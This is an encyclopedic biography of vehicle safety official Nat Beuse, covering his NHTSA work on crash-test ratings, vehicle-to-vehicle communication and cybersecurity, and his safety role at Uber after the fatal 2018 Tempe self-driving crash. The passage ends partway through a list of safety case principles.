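# Nat Beuse: a career in vehicle safety at NHTSA, Uber and Aurora

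## Education and first posts at the US road safety regulator

Nathaniel "Nat" Beuse is a former US vehicle safety official who became an industry executive. He worked first for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets safety rules for motor vehicles and oversees recalls, and left as its head of vehicle safety research. In late 2018 he joined the self-driving unit of the ride-hailing company Uber. In 2021 he moved to Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, which bought that unit. Aurora named him its first Chief Safety Officer in April 2023.

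### How the United States regulates vehicle safety

NHTSA is part of the Department of Transportation. Its main tool is the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which every new vehicle must meet. The standards cover areas including seat belts, airbags, door latches and children's car seats. The Congressional Research Service (2021) counted them among the causes of an 80 percent fall in the traffic fatality rate, along with new vehicle designs and greater automation.

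Under the system of self-certification, which Beuse would later defend before Congress, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet the standards, and no official approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA runs its own compliance tests. If a product violates a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify owners and provide a free remedy.

The hard part of a recall is often reaching the owners. Child seat manufacturers must write to the most recent purchaser they know of, but many never learn who bought the seat. NHTSA therefore made them enclose a postage-paid registration form with every seat, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2005) in the Federal Register. Even a well-known recall can remain incomplete. In early 2021, more than five years after the 2015 Takata recall, nearly 16 million potentially defective airbags had still not been replaced,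 according to the Congressional Research Service.

Alongside its safety standards, NHTSA runs the New Car Assessment Program, which rates new cars from one to five stars for buyers. The ratings are not binding. In *Consumer Information; Safety Rating Program for Child Restraint Systems* (2002), a rule for which Beuse was one of the contacts, the agency explained that a manufacturer may sell a product however low its rating, as long as it meets the standards.

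The difference affects how fast NHTSA can act. A new standard has to leave manufacturers time to redesign their products. The trade association for child seat makers wanted the same lead time, and a guaranteed chance to comment, whenever NHTSA changed a rating. NHTSA refused to commit to either, although it often asks for comments anyway. It reasoned that ratings are meant to inform buyers about products already on sale, and that delay would keep that information from them.

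Research supports both regulation and consumer information, which NHTSA treated as a complement to regulation. The agency planned its rules for 2005 to 2009 together with the research to support them. *Mr. Nat Beuse*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory biography from Beuse's later years at the agency, adds that research also supports guidelines that prompt manufacturers to act voluntarily.

### The frontal crash test as a standard and as a rating

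For most of the 2000s, NHTSA used nearly the same frontal crash test for both purposes. A cable towed the car head-on into a fixed, rigid barrier, with belted dummies in the front seats. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 208, on occupant protection, set the belted test's speed at 30 mph (48 km/h). The car passed if the dummies' readings stayed within the standard's injury limits.

The rating test ran at 35 mph (56 km/h). Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so those five extra miles per hour meant about 36 percent more energy, enough to bring out differences between cars that had all passed at 30. NHTSA described the scoring in the Federal Register (2004). Two dummies the size of an average man sat in front, and instruments recorded the acceleration of the head and chest. Injury risk curves turned each reading into a probability of serious injury, and a formula combined the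 two:

P(combined) = P(head) + P(chest) − P(head) × P(chest)

The subtraction avoids double-counting cases in which both the head and chest are injured. A combined risk of 10 percent or less earned five stars, 11 to 20 percent four, 21 to 35 percent three, 36 to 45 percent two, and anything higher earned one. For example, a 10 percent risk to the head and a 15 percent risk to the chest gave a combined risk of 23.5 percent, which earned three stars.

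This arrangement was due to end because NHTSA had already decided to raise the belted test under Standard No. 208 to 35 mph, phased in from September 2007. Every car would then have to pass at the speed used for the rating, which had previously been higher than the law required. What to do about the rating was one of the first questions that the public record links to Beuse.

### Education and technical papers

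Beuse holds a bachelor's degree in biomedical engineering and a master's in mechanical engineering, both from Marquette University in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, according to *Nathaniel Beuse*, a speaker biography from the 2017 SXSW festival.

His early papers combine the two subjects. The online bibliography wbldb lists him as lead author of a 2002 conference paper on a full frontal barrier crash at 56 km/h, the speed of the rating test, with the "5th percentile" dummy, which represents a woman smaller than about 95 percent of adult women. A 2003 paper, on which Beuse was third author, compared how vehicles performed in full frontal crashes with small female and mid-sized male occupants. That year he and five colleagues also evaluated measures of vehicle stiffness taken from the rating tests. He contributed to two studies of head injury as well, one of them on people sitting on the struck side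 in side impacts.

In August 2003 NHTSA proposed adding a 35 mph test with the same size of small dummy to Standard No. 208, and a year later it asked whether the star rating should use one too. Beuse was studying this type of crash before the agency raised it publicly, but it is unclear how far his papers shaped either proposal.

### The New Car Assessment Program

The earliest firm date for Beuse at NHTSA is 5 November 2002. NHTSA's child seat rule of that day lists him in its Office of Crashworthiness Standards, which dealt with how vehicles and equipment protect people in a crash. In a companion notice, NHTSA called him "Nathaniel Beuse of the New Car Assessment Program". He was the contact for a pilot project on how child seats perform in crash tests. His colleague Brian Park handled a parallel pilot, which put child seats into cars the programme was already crashing. NHTSA wanted the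 results before deciding whether to rate either seats or cars on protecting children. In the meantime, it started a simpler rating for how easy child seats are to use.

Beuse told a 2022 hearing of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Road Ahead for Automated Vehicles*, that he had led the New Car Assessment Program. NHTSA's notices from these years neither confirm nor contradict this. The agency lists him without a title as a technical contact, the official who answers outsiders' questions, so the dates of his leadership are unknown. The decisions in the notices are the agency's, though he probably did much of the work on some of them.

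Beuse was the sole technical contact in October 2004, when NHTSA asked whether and how to change the frontal rating. The agency could leave the test alone, raise the speed to 40 mph, add smaller dummies, or add an offset crash, in which only part of the car's front strikes the barrier. It could also count neck and leg injuries, or require a combined risk of 5 percent or less for five stars.

Critics thought change was overdue. The consumer group Public Citizen pointed out that 88 percent of the 2003 models tested had earned four or five stars for the driver, compared with 30 percent of 1979 models. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, took a similar view in April 2005. Its report *Vehicle Safety* found that scores differed so little that the programme gave manufacturers little incentive to improve. The high scores were also a sign of success, since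 cars had become safer in this kind of crash, but they did little to help buyers choose.

The seventeen comments summarised in the Federal Register's *Frontal New Car Assessment Program* (2005) show no agreement on the remedy. Public Citizen and another safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, wanted the 40 mph test, and Public Citizen argued that deadly frontal crashes happen disproportionately at speeds above 35 mph. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Nissan objected that manufacturers would respond with stiffer cars and more aggressive airbags, which would cancel out the benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that runs its own crash tests, made the same objection, so it was more than industry self-interest. Subaru, Nissan, BMW and Porsche joined the safety groups in supporting the offset crash test. DaimlerChrysler and Honda both opposed a stricter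 five-star limit, DaimlerChrysler because it feared more aggressive restraints and Honda because it feared softer ones that would protect less well at high speed.

In December 2005, NHTSA left the crash-test speed, dummies and star-rating bands unchanged, pending more research. Park, not Beuse, was the contact for that decision.

NHTSA proposed a wider overhaul in January 2007 and held a public hearing that March. Joan Claybrook, who had run the agency when the programme began, urged it in *Testimony of Joan Claybrook on Suggestions for Enhancements* to end its "current stagnation". She asked for an offset test, ratings for rear seats and rear impacts, and letter grades instead of stars.

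NHTSA published the outcome in July 2008 in *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program*, which listed Beuse as the first technical contact. The agency reported that 98 percent of 2007 models had earned four or five stars for the driver in the frontal test. It kept the 35 mph barrier crash but introduced new dummies and injury measures. It also added a side test in which the car strikes a pole with a small female dummy on board, and an overall score that combined the front, side and rollover ratings. It scheduled the changes for model year 2010. At the hearing, NHTSA had also raised the possibility of letting manufacturers test their own cars and publish the stars, which would have extended self-certification from the standards to the ratings.

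Child seat ratings had developed the same problem as car ratings. NHTSA graded each feature of a seat as good, acceptable or poor, worth three, two or one points, and gave more weight to features whose misuse could cause severe injury. A weighted average of 2.40 or more earned an A, and by 2007 most seats had one. Beuse was the technical contact when NHTSA proposed a revision that November, and again when it finalized the revision in February 2008 with new features to grade, new criteria and a different scoring system. The revision also replaced the letters with stars, whereas Claybrook had wanted car ratings to change from stars to letters.

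### Crash avoidance and the disputed start date

By the time of the child seat proposal, Beuse had changed offices. The Federal Register's *Consumer Information; Rating Program for Child Restraint Systems* (2007) places him in the Office of Crash Avoidance Standards. NHTSA uses "crashworthiness" for how well a vehicle protects the people inside it during a crash, for example with airbags, and "crash avoidance" for preventing the crash. His new office writes the binding standards for crash avoidance equipment, including brakes, tyres, lamps and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid.

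Child seats are a crashworthiness matter, so he seems to have taken unfinished work with him. The 2008 overhaul covered both fields. For the first time, the New Car Assessment Program would tell buyers whether a car had certain crash avoidance technologies. NHTSA had picked stability control, lane departure warning and forward collision warning as candidates. One version of the plan counted them, so a car with all three got an A and a car with one got a C. Another gave more credit to technologies that prevented more crashes, so a car with stability control alone might earn a B.

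Beuse went on to direct the office. In his 2022 testimony he gave his title as "Director for the Office of Crash Avoidance Standards", while SXSW lists it as "Office Director for Crash Avoidance Rulemaking". These are almost certainly the same job, since writing standards is rulemaking. It is unclear when he was appointed. The 2007 notice gives his office and telephone number but not his rank, so he may have become director before or after it.

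The date Beuse entered federal service is just as uncertain. In written testimony on Aurora's behalf, he told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had spent "nearly twenty years serving the American public" before entering the private sector. He moved to Uber in November 2018, which suggests he started around 1999 or 2000. The Org's *Nat Beuse*, an unofficial online profile, lists him at the Department of Transportation only from July 2007, a little over eleven years before he moved to Uber.

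The profile cannot be right about when he started, because NHTSA was already giving out his telephone number in November 2002. It probably records a promotion in July 2007 and leaves out the years before it, though no document confirms this. It describes him over those eleven years as a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career managers in the federal government, and July 2007 is four months before he first appears under crash avoidance. The notices account for sixteen of the nearly twenty years. The rest depends on Beuse's own statement, which is plausible but gives no starting year.

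## Head of vehicle safety research at NHTSA

Beuse moved from writing standards to running research between early 2013 and the summer of 2014. NHTSA still listed him as head of Crash Avoidance Standards on a chart archived in February 2013. In August 2014 he spoke at an industry conference in Michigan, and Finlay (2014) called him an associate administrator in *Still Far Too Many Accidents, NHTSA Official Says*. He held the full title of Associate Administrator for Vehicle Safety Research until he left for Uber in late 2018.

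He was responsible for research on automation, cybersecurity, communication between vehicles and crash safety, according to SXSW. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory biography also lists heavy vehicles and biomechanics, the study of how crash forces injure the body, which was close to his training. He also ran the Vehicle Research and Test Center in East Liberty, Ohio, where NHTSA does much of its laboratory work.

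The best record of his work in the post is his testimony at two House hearings in 2015, one in June on vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) and one in November on internet-connected cars. His prepared statements set out the agency's position, but his answers to lawmakers are more revealing because he had to explain how much the evidence showed.

### How V2V warns a driver

Beuse (2015) described how V2V works in *Driving a Safer Tomorrow*, his written testimony for the June hearing. Cars use short-range radio to send each other their position and direction of travel, so they can detect each other around a corner or through a truck, where cameras and radar cannot.

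Each car broadcasts its position, speed and heading ten times a second. At 45 mph, that is one message roughly every 7 feet (2 metres). Nearby cars compare the sender's path with their own and warn their drivers if the two cars are about to collide. If a building hid two cars from each other at a crossroads and one was about to run a red light, both drivers could get a warning before either saw the other car.

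The system only works if drivers can rely on messages from unfamiliar cars. NHTSA and its partners were therefore developing a system of digital certificates, similar to those web browsers use to check a site's identity. Beuse told Congress that the messages would not identify the vehicle and that NHTSA did not expect the system to store them.

The radio technology was called dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). It used frequencies around 5.9 GHz, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of the airwaves, had set aside for transport in 1999.

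### The Ann Arbor trial and the 80 percent claim

The main field evidence came from a trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where ordinary residents drove about 3,000 equipped vehicles for a year. The University of Michigan ran the trial, and the Department of Transportation managed it through a joint programme office outside Beuse's control. Peter Sweatman, who directed the university's transport research institute, gave more exact figures at the June hearing. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications and Connected Roadways of the Future* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2016) records his count of 2,843 vehicles, 35 million miles and 115 billion messages over two years, so he was evidently counting a longer period than Beuse.

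The trial showed that devices from different manufacturers could exchange messages securely in normal traffic. It provided weaker evidence that V2V prevents crashes. Sweatman said volunteers had reported that warnings saved them from crashes, but such reports cannot show what would have happened without the warnings. Beuse acknowledged that the prototype warnings needed more work before NHTSA could set minimum performance requirements for them.

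Beuse's most noticed figure was his estimate that V2V could "potentially address" about 80 percent of crashes involving two or more vehicles. In his spoken statement he limited this to crashes with unimpaired drivers. Janice Schakowsky, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, took the figure to mean that V2V might prevent four out of five accidents. Her colleague Frank Pallone asked whether it could save 18,400 lives a year, which is 80 percent of the 23,000 people killed in crashes that did not involve alcohol.

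Beuse disagreed, replying that the 80 percent was the "target population", meaning the crashes in which V2V might be of some use. NHTSA had estimated actual benefits for only two warnings, chosen because no existing system did the same job. Together they could prevent more than half a million crashes and save about 1,000 lives. That is around 9 percent of the 5.7 million crashes and 3 percent of the 32,719 deaths in 2013, far less than most listeners would have taken "80 percent" to mean. Beuse thought the estimate was probably low because it left out every other use of V2V, and he said that no other technology NHTSA was studying came close.

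The benefits would also arrive slowly, since V2V helps only when both cars have it. If 30 percent of cars had the radio and met at random, only 9 percent of encounters would involve two equipped cars. Schakowsky pointed out that the average car on the road was 12 years old. Beuse expected benefits to appear about three years after a final rule, and sooner if owners fitted the devices to older cars.

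Leonard Lance, a Republican member, raised the concern that drivers might rely on the warnings and pay less attention. Beuse had worked on the rule that made electronic stability control compulsory, and he replied that people had predicted then that drivers would go faster because the car would correct their mistakes. He said NHTSA had not seen this in its data but was still studying the question.

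### The V2V rule and the loss of its radio band

NHTSA took the first formal step towards a V2V standard in August 2014, when it published a notice asking for comments. It was considering a requirement for the radio and its security features in every new car and light truck, but not for any particular warning, leaving manufacturers to compete on warnings. It received more than 900 comments. According to Beuse, car manufacturers wanted the government to set common operating rules and protect the radio band, suppliers thought the technology was ready for initial use, and safety groups supported it as long as nothing interfered with the signal.

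Interference was the weak point. In June, Tony Cárdenas, a Democrat from California, asked how NHTSA would prevent communication delays between two cars approaching each other. Beuse replied that all the research so far was based on the assumption of no interference in the band, and that NHTSA would have to reassess if that changed. The FCC was already considering whether to let Wi-Fi devices share the band.

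Republicans criticised the plan on different grounds in November. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Internet of Cars* (2016) records John Mica complaining that the government had spent $500 million testing a technology from the age of the flip phone. Beuse said the money belonged to the department's joint programme office, not NHTSA. Will Hurd asked why the government was involved at all when private companies would probably build something better. He compared the project to a failed federal attempt to make two health record systems work together.

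Beuse told Hurd that nobody responding to the 2014 notice had called DSRC the wrong technology or opposed a mandate, and that NHTSA would consider an alternative if the data supported one. Earlier he had told another member, Blake Farenthold, that connected cars needed a mandate "to get that market to go." He did not think every safety technology needed one, and at the same hearing he praised a voluntary effort by manufacturers to make automatic emergency braking standard. The difference makes sense, because automatic braking protects its buyer from the first day, whereas a V2V radio is of little use until other people have one.

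Harry Lightsey of General Motors, which planned to put V2V in a 2017 Cadillac, supported Beuse. He said that industry had spent at least as much as the government, and that DSRC was the only technology known to be fast enough to prevent a collision. Dean Garfield, who represented technology companies, thought it was too early to choose between DSRC and newer cellular systems.

FedScoop's *Lawmakers don't want feds to lead on connected car tech* reported that NHTSA would finalise its system in early 2016, but Beuse had promised only a proposal that year. The proposal appeared on 12 January 2017, eight days before a change of president. Beuse had promised to keep an open mind, but the proposed standard, No. 150, would have allowed other radio technologies only if they could communicate with DSRC. NHTSA received 492 comments. Most of the organisations supported a mandate, while most of the individuals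 were worried about hacking, privacy or the health effects of radio waves.

The rule never took effect. In November 2020, two years after Beuse had left, the FCC gave the lower 45 MHz of the band to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi. It kept 30 MHz for transport and began moving that from DSRC to cellular V2X, a rival technology that also lets devices communicate directly, without a phone mast. Transport bodies tried to overturn the decision and failed, according to Traffic Technology Today's *USA’s FCC announces final rules for C-V2X use in 5.9GHz band*. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in November 2023, explaining in the Federal Register that V2V still held "tremendous promise" but that the agency could not reasonably rewrite the proposal around a new technology and a smaller band.

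In November 2024, the FCC's *Second Report and Order* added the technical rules for cellular V2X to the agency's regulations. ITS America, a trade association that had long promoted connected vehicles, welcomed the change in *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024) because public agencies and companies could now install the equipment without temporary waivers. The FCC refused to reimburse those who had already invested in DSRC for the cost of switching, as Fitzgerald and Harper note in *US FCC adopts new ITS rules to govern C-V2X deployment*. DSRC is being phased out, and the FCC (2024) set 14 December 2026 as the final date for existing licences.

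Hurd and Garfield were therefore right that a competitor to DSRC would emerge, but a mandate may still have been necessary. Beuse had argued that the V2V market would not start without one, and the withdrawal left US manufacturers with no obligation to install V2V of any kind.

### Cybersecurity and the limits of regulation

In the summer before the November hearing, researchers showed that they could hack a Jeep. A recall in July 2015 covered up to 1.4 million vehicles. In his written testimony, *The Internet of Cars*, Beuse (2015) called it the first recall on record over cybersecurity and said that NHTSA had "influenced" it.

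NHTSA had been working on the subject for some years. In 2012, before Beuse took over research, it set up a division called Electronic Systems Safety Research to study the safety, security and reliability of vehicle electronics. Staff at East Liberty tested cars for weaknesses. Beuse mentioned in June that *Consumer Reports* had filmed a hacking demonstration there. His testimony listed five aims:

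1. build up knowledge and research tools;
2. help industry adopt good practices, voluntary standards and ways to share information;
3. encourage new technical solutions;
4. study whether mandatory minimum requirements were feasible;
5. gather facts for future policy and regulation.

The research covered several layers of defence, including making cars harder to hack and having them detect an attack and respond safely. NHTSA was also examining whether to separate the radio from the brakes completely or let them communicate through a controlled gateway. Beuse told Schakowsky that manufacturers had no common approach to this, and that some existing gateways might not work.

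He argued that regulation could not be the only answer, because threats "simply move too fast and are too varied". A federal rule must be proposed, opened for comment and finalised, and attackers may have moved on by then. Best practices are quicker to update. He also wanted manufacturers to warn each other, writing that repairing the recalled cars was not enough because other companies' vehicles might have the same flaw. NHTSA had encouraged the industry to set up an information-sharing centre for this purpose, and it was about to open.

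There were good reasons to doubt that voluntary action would be enough. Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat from Illinois, cited a Bloomberg report that one manufacturer had waited 18 months to tell regulators about the flaw behind the July hack. Khaliah Barnes of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, criticised the industry's existing pledge on privacy and security for lacking meaningful enforcement. She wanted Congress to give NHTSA the power to write binding rules. Sandy Lobenstein of Toyota disagreed, arguing that government standards might encourage companies to do no more than comply.

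When asked whether cars needed their own regulator or could rely on a voluntary framework from the government's standards institute, Beuse said it "might be all of that". NHTSA was working on best practices first, he said, but "if there's a need to set a floor, we will do so."

NHTSA had missed a deadline of its own, which made his argument about speed harder to make. A 2012 law had given the Department of Transportation two years to examine whether electronic systems in cars needed safety standards. Mica, who had helped write the law, asked where the report was. Beuse said it was still under review and had "taken way too long". Mica gave him ten days to hand over a draft.

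### The 94 percent figure

At both hearings, Beuse blamed driver error for about 94 percent of crashes. He used the figure to explain why NHTSA was investing in technology that warns drivers or acts for them. Gerald Connolly, a Democrat from Virginia, gave the same figure at the November hearing as the share of fatalities, rather than crashes, caused by human error.

The number comes from NHTSA's National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey. Investigators examined 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and gave each one a single "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. In 94 percent of cases they assigned that reason to a driver. The rest were split about evenly among vehicles, the environment and unknown reasons. In its summary of the results, published a few months before Beuse testified, NHTSA warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the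 cause of the crash or as a finding of fault, so "due to driver error" overstated the result.

The distinction matters because a crash usually has several causes. Suppose a driver brakes too late at a badly lit junction with a hidden stop sign. The survey would probably record a driver error, although better lighting might also have prevented the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot issue rules. In January 2022 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called on the Department of Transportation to stop using the figure. She objected that it put the blame on drivers and took attention away from roads, vehicles and policy.

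The figure supports part of Beuse's case. If the last failure before a crash is usually the driver's, a system that steps in at that moment could help in many crashes. But the figure does not show that automation would prevent 94 percent of crashes, because an automated car has to avoid the human error without adding errors of its own, and some human errors are choices, such as driving too fast. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated from the same survey that cars with better perception than humans, and which were never drowsy, drunk or ill, would prevent only about a third of crashes if those were their only advantages. To prevent most of the others, designers would have to program the cars to favor safety over speed and convenience.

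### Federal guidance on automated vehicles

NHTSA had published a preliminary policy statement on automated vehicles in 2013. The *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016 went much further, asking developers to send NHTSA a safety assessment covering fifteen areas. Developers were to explain where and under what conditions the vehicle could drive itself, how it detected and responded to hazards, what it did when something failed, and how they had tested it. Other areas included cybersecurity, data recording, privacy and ethical choices.

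A year later, under a new administration, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* replaced this policy. It cut the list to twelve areas, dropping privacy, ethics, and registration and certification. Developers could publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment", but they did not have to submit it or wait for NHTSA's approval before testing or selling a vehicle.

Both documents were guidance, so a company could say little or nothing in response without penalty. NHTSA relied on guidance partly because, under self-certification, a binding standard needs an objective test that manufacturers can apply to their own vehicles, and no accepted test existed for a car that drives itself. It also wanted to avoid fixing rules around a technology that was still changing, and Beuse had made a similar argument about cybersecurity. The NTSB later criticised NHTSA for relying on voluntary guidance. In January 2025,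 NHTSA proposed another voluntary scheme for automated vehicles, which it has since withdrawn.

Beuse's own part in the guidance is unclear. According to his Oak Ridge National Laboratory biography, he was responsible for establishing NHTSA's research on automation. His office's research also informed voluntary guidelines, so it probably contributed to both documents, but the biography does not credit him with writing either.

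## Uber's self-driving unit, 2018 to 2021

On 3 December 2018, Uber confirmed that it had hired Beuse for its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), according to The Star (2018). Nearly nine months earlier, one of the unit's test cars had killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in the first death involving a self-driving car. Beuse was head of vehicle safety research at NHTSA at the time. When he joined Uber, its self-driving cars had not yet returned to public roads.

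In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Uber hires an NHTSA veteran to bolster its self-driving car plans* (2018), Beuse called Uber's approach "an opportunity to make a difference in the safe commercialization" of self-driving technology. He added that he had spent considerable time on the technology in recent years.

That experience was also the main reason critics objected to the move. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog counted Beuse as at least the sixth senior safety official to leave government for a self-driving car developer. Shar (2018) reported in *Revolving Door Of Former NHTSA Big Wigs Is Unsafe For Industry* that the group demanded such officials wait seven years before working for these companies. The group argued that the public could not trust rules written by people who might later work for the companies they regulated. It cited an inspector general's count of 40 officials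 who had left NHTSA for carmakers, their law firms or their consultants between 1984 and 2010. Seven had held Beuse's rank of associate administrator.

Beuse had probably seen the demand before. In 2016 the group's privacy director, John Simpson, wrote to the transport secretary and the head of NHTSA asking them to pledge the same seven-year wait, and sent Beuse a copy.

Consumer Watchdog was concerned that the prospect of an industry job can influence an official even without an explicit deal. Such influence is hard to prove or rule out, and the group did not show that Beuse had favoured Uber or any other company while in office. Uber ATG also badly needed people who understood safety, and a seven-year ban would have kept many of them away.

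It is unclear which job Beuse held first at Uber. The Org lists him as both "Head of Safety for Self Driving" and "Director of SDV [self-driving vehicle] Standards" and gives one date range for both, November 2018 to January 2021. He was head of safety by August 2019, when he spoke for Uber in the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *Uber ATG Joins SAE International, Ford, General Motors and Toyota* (2019). He may have started in standards and been promoted within nine months, or held both titles at once. The second is plausible because a Center for Automotive Research biography from his Uber years describes the head of safety's office as leading the development of safety standards and overseeing operational safety and product engineering safety.

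### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself around a test route in Tempe at about 45 mph, with one vehicle operator on board. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. With full braking, the car could have stopped in 2.1 seconds.

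NTSB investigators used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
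| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around her |
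| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The small drop in speed had nothing to do with Herzberg: the car was slowing for a planned right turn.

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were and that vehicles and bicycles would generally follow their lane. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its vehicle operators to watch for them.

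A second set of design choices governed the last 1.2 seconds. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, about 7 metres per second squared, the system first waited one second. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system did not brake hard. A car braking at 0.71 g loses nearly 16 mph every second, so hard braking can make even an unavoidable collision much less severe.

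Uber had also set the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated driving system was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated its system with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

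Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so 17 out of 20 is not a reliable estimate of her chances. But a physical test supports the broader conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

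The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down lasted about five seconds and ended one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system in control.

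Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber had no safety division and left a safety manager's duties to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

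### The NTSB's findings and Beuse's response

The NTSB adopted its report on 19 November 2019 and named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also found that Uber ATG had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of protection against their complacency, all of which it attributed to the unit's "inadequate safety culture". Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona prosecutors had said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

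Responding for Uber, Beuse said the company remained "committed to improving the safety of our self-driving program" and had already made significant improvements, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* (2019).

Uber ATG resumed testing on public roads on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two operators in each car again, and a camera alerted them whenever the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber's own system no longer delayed braking by a second, kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks.

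Beuse can take little credit for these changes, since he joined only weeks before testing resumed. Uber had simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, before he left NHTSA, and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. He was better placed to influence slower reforms, such as the safety management system that the NTSB asked Uber ATG to finish setting up. This is a formal process for finding, assessing and controlling risks, long used in aviation, and Uber expected the work to take until 2024. But an aviation safety specialist led it, and the NTSB sent its recommendation to the unit's chief executive, Eric Meyhofer.

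The NTSB also mentioned a new head of Uber's safety department but did not name the person. It said the department's leaders had more than 20 years of experience in safety management, including setting up safety management systems. That description does not closely match Beuse, whose background was in vehicle standards and research.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt praised Uber's cooperation. Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing* reports that he noted Uber was now building a safety management system and pressed other developers on whether they were too, saying, "You do not have to have the crash first."

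The board also criticized NHTSA, Beuse's former agency. NHTSA had issued voluntary guidance in 2016 and 2017, and again in October 2018, shortly before Beuse left. The NTSB objected that the guidance gave developers few details on how to meet its safety goals, and that NHTSA did not evaluate their self-assessments. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. Uber ATG was among the 16, but it published its assessment more than seven months after the crash.

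The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every developer testing on public roads to submit a self-assessment, and that it evaluate whether each one included adequate safeguards, such as monitoring of vehicle operators. Jennifer Homendy, then a board member, said that NHTSA had "put technology advancement here before saving lives". In August 2020 the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, complained in *NHTSA Fails the AV Test* that the agency was ignoring an NTSB recommendation.

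This criticism applies only partly to Beuse. He was a senior official at an agency that chose voluntary guidance, and he had defended a similar approach to cybersecurity before Congress, but the NTSB did not name him. Mandatory self-assessments might not have prevented the crash, since a company can promise to monitor its operators and then fail to. An evaluation that continued during testing, as the NTSB proposed, would have had a better chance of revealing that the recordings went unwatched.

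### The safety case framework

Uber ATG published a safety case framework in July 2019, four months before the NTSB's findings. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each can be supported with specific evidence, such as test results or training records. The claim is "acceptably safe" rather than "safe" because some risk always remains, as Aurora later explained in its introduction to the method.

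A safety case framework is the full set of claims from which a company selects those that apply to a particular safety case. For example, a case for testing with a vehicle operator needs claims about the operator's training and attention, which a case for an empty car can leave out. Quartz called the release the industry's first "safety case", but Uber had published only the claims, without the supporting evidence.

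At the top of the version that Aurora later published is the claim that its self-driving vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five principles support it, with the same names as Uber's:

- **Proficient:** the vehicle drives safely when everything is working normally.
- **Fail-safe:** it remains acceptably safe when something breaks.
- **Continuously improving:** the company evaluates potential safety problems and corrects them.
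- **Resilient:** the vehicle remains acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and events that nobody can avoid.
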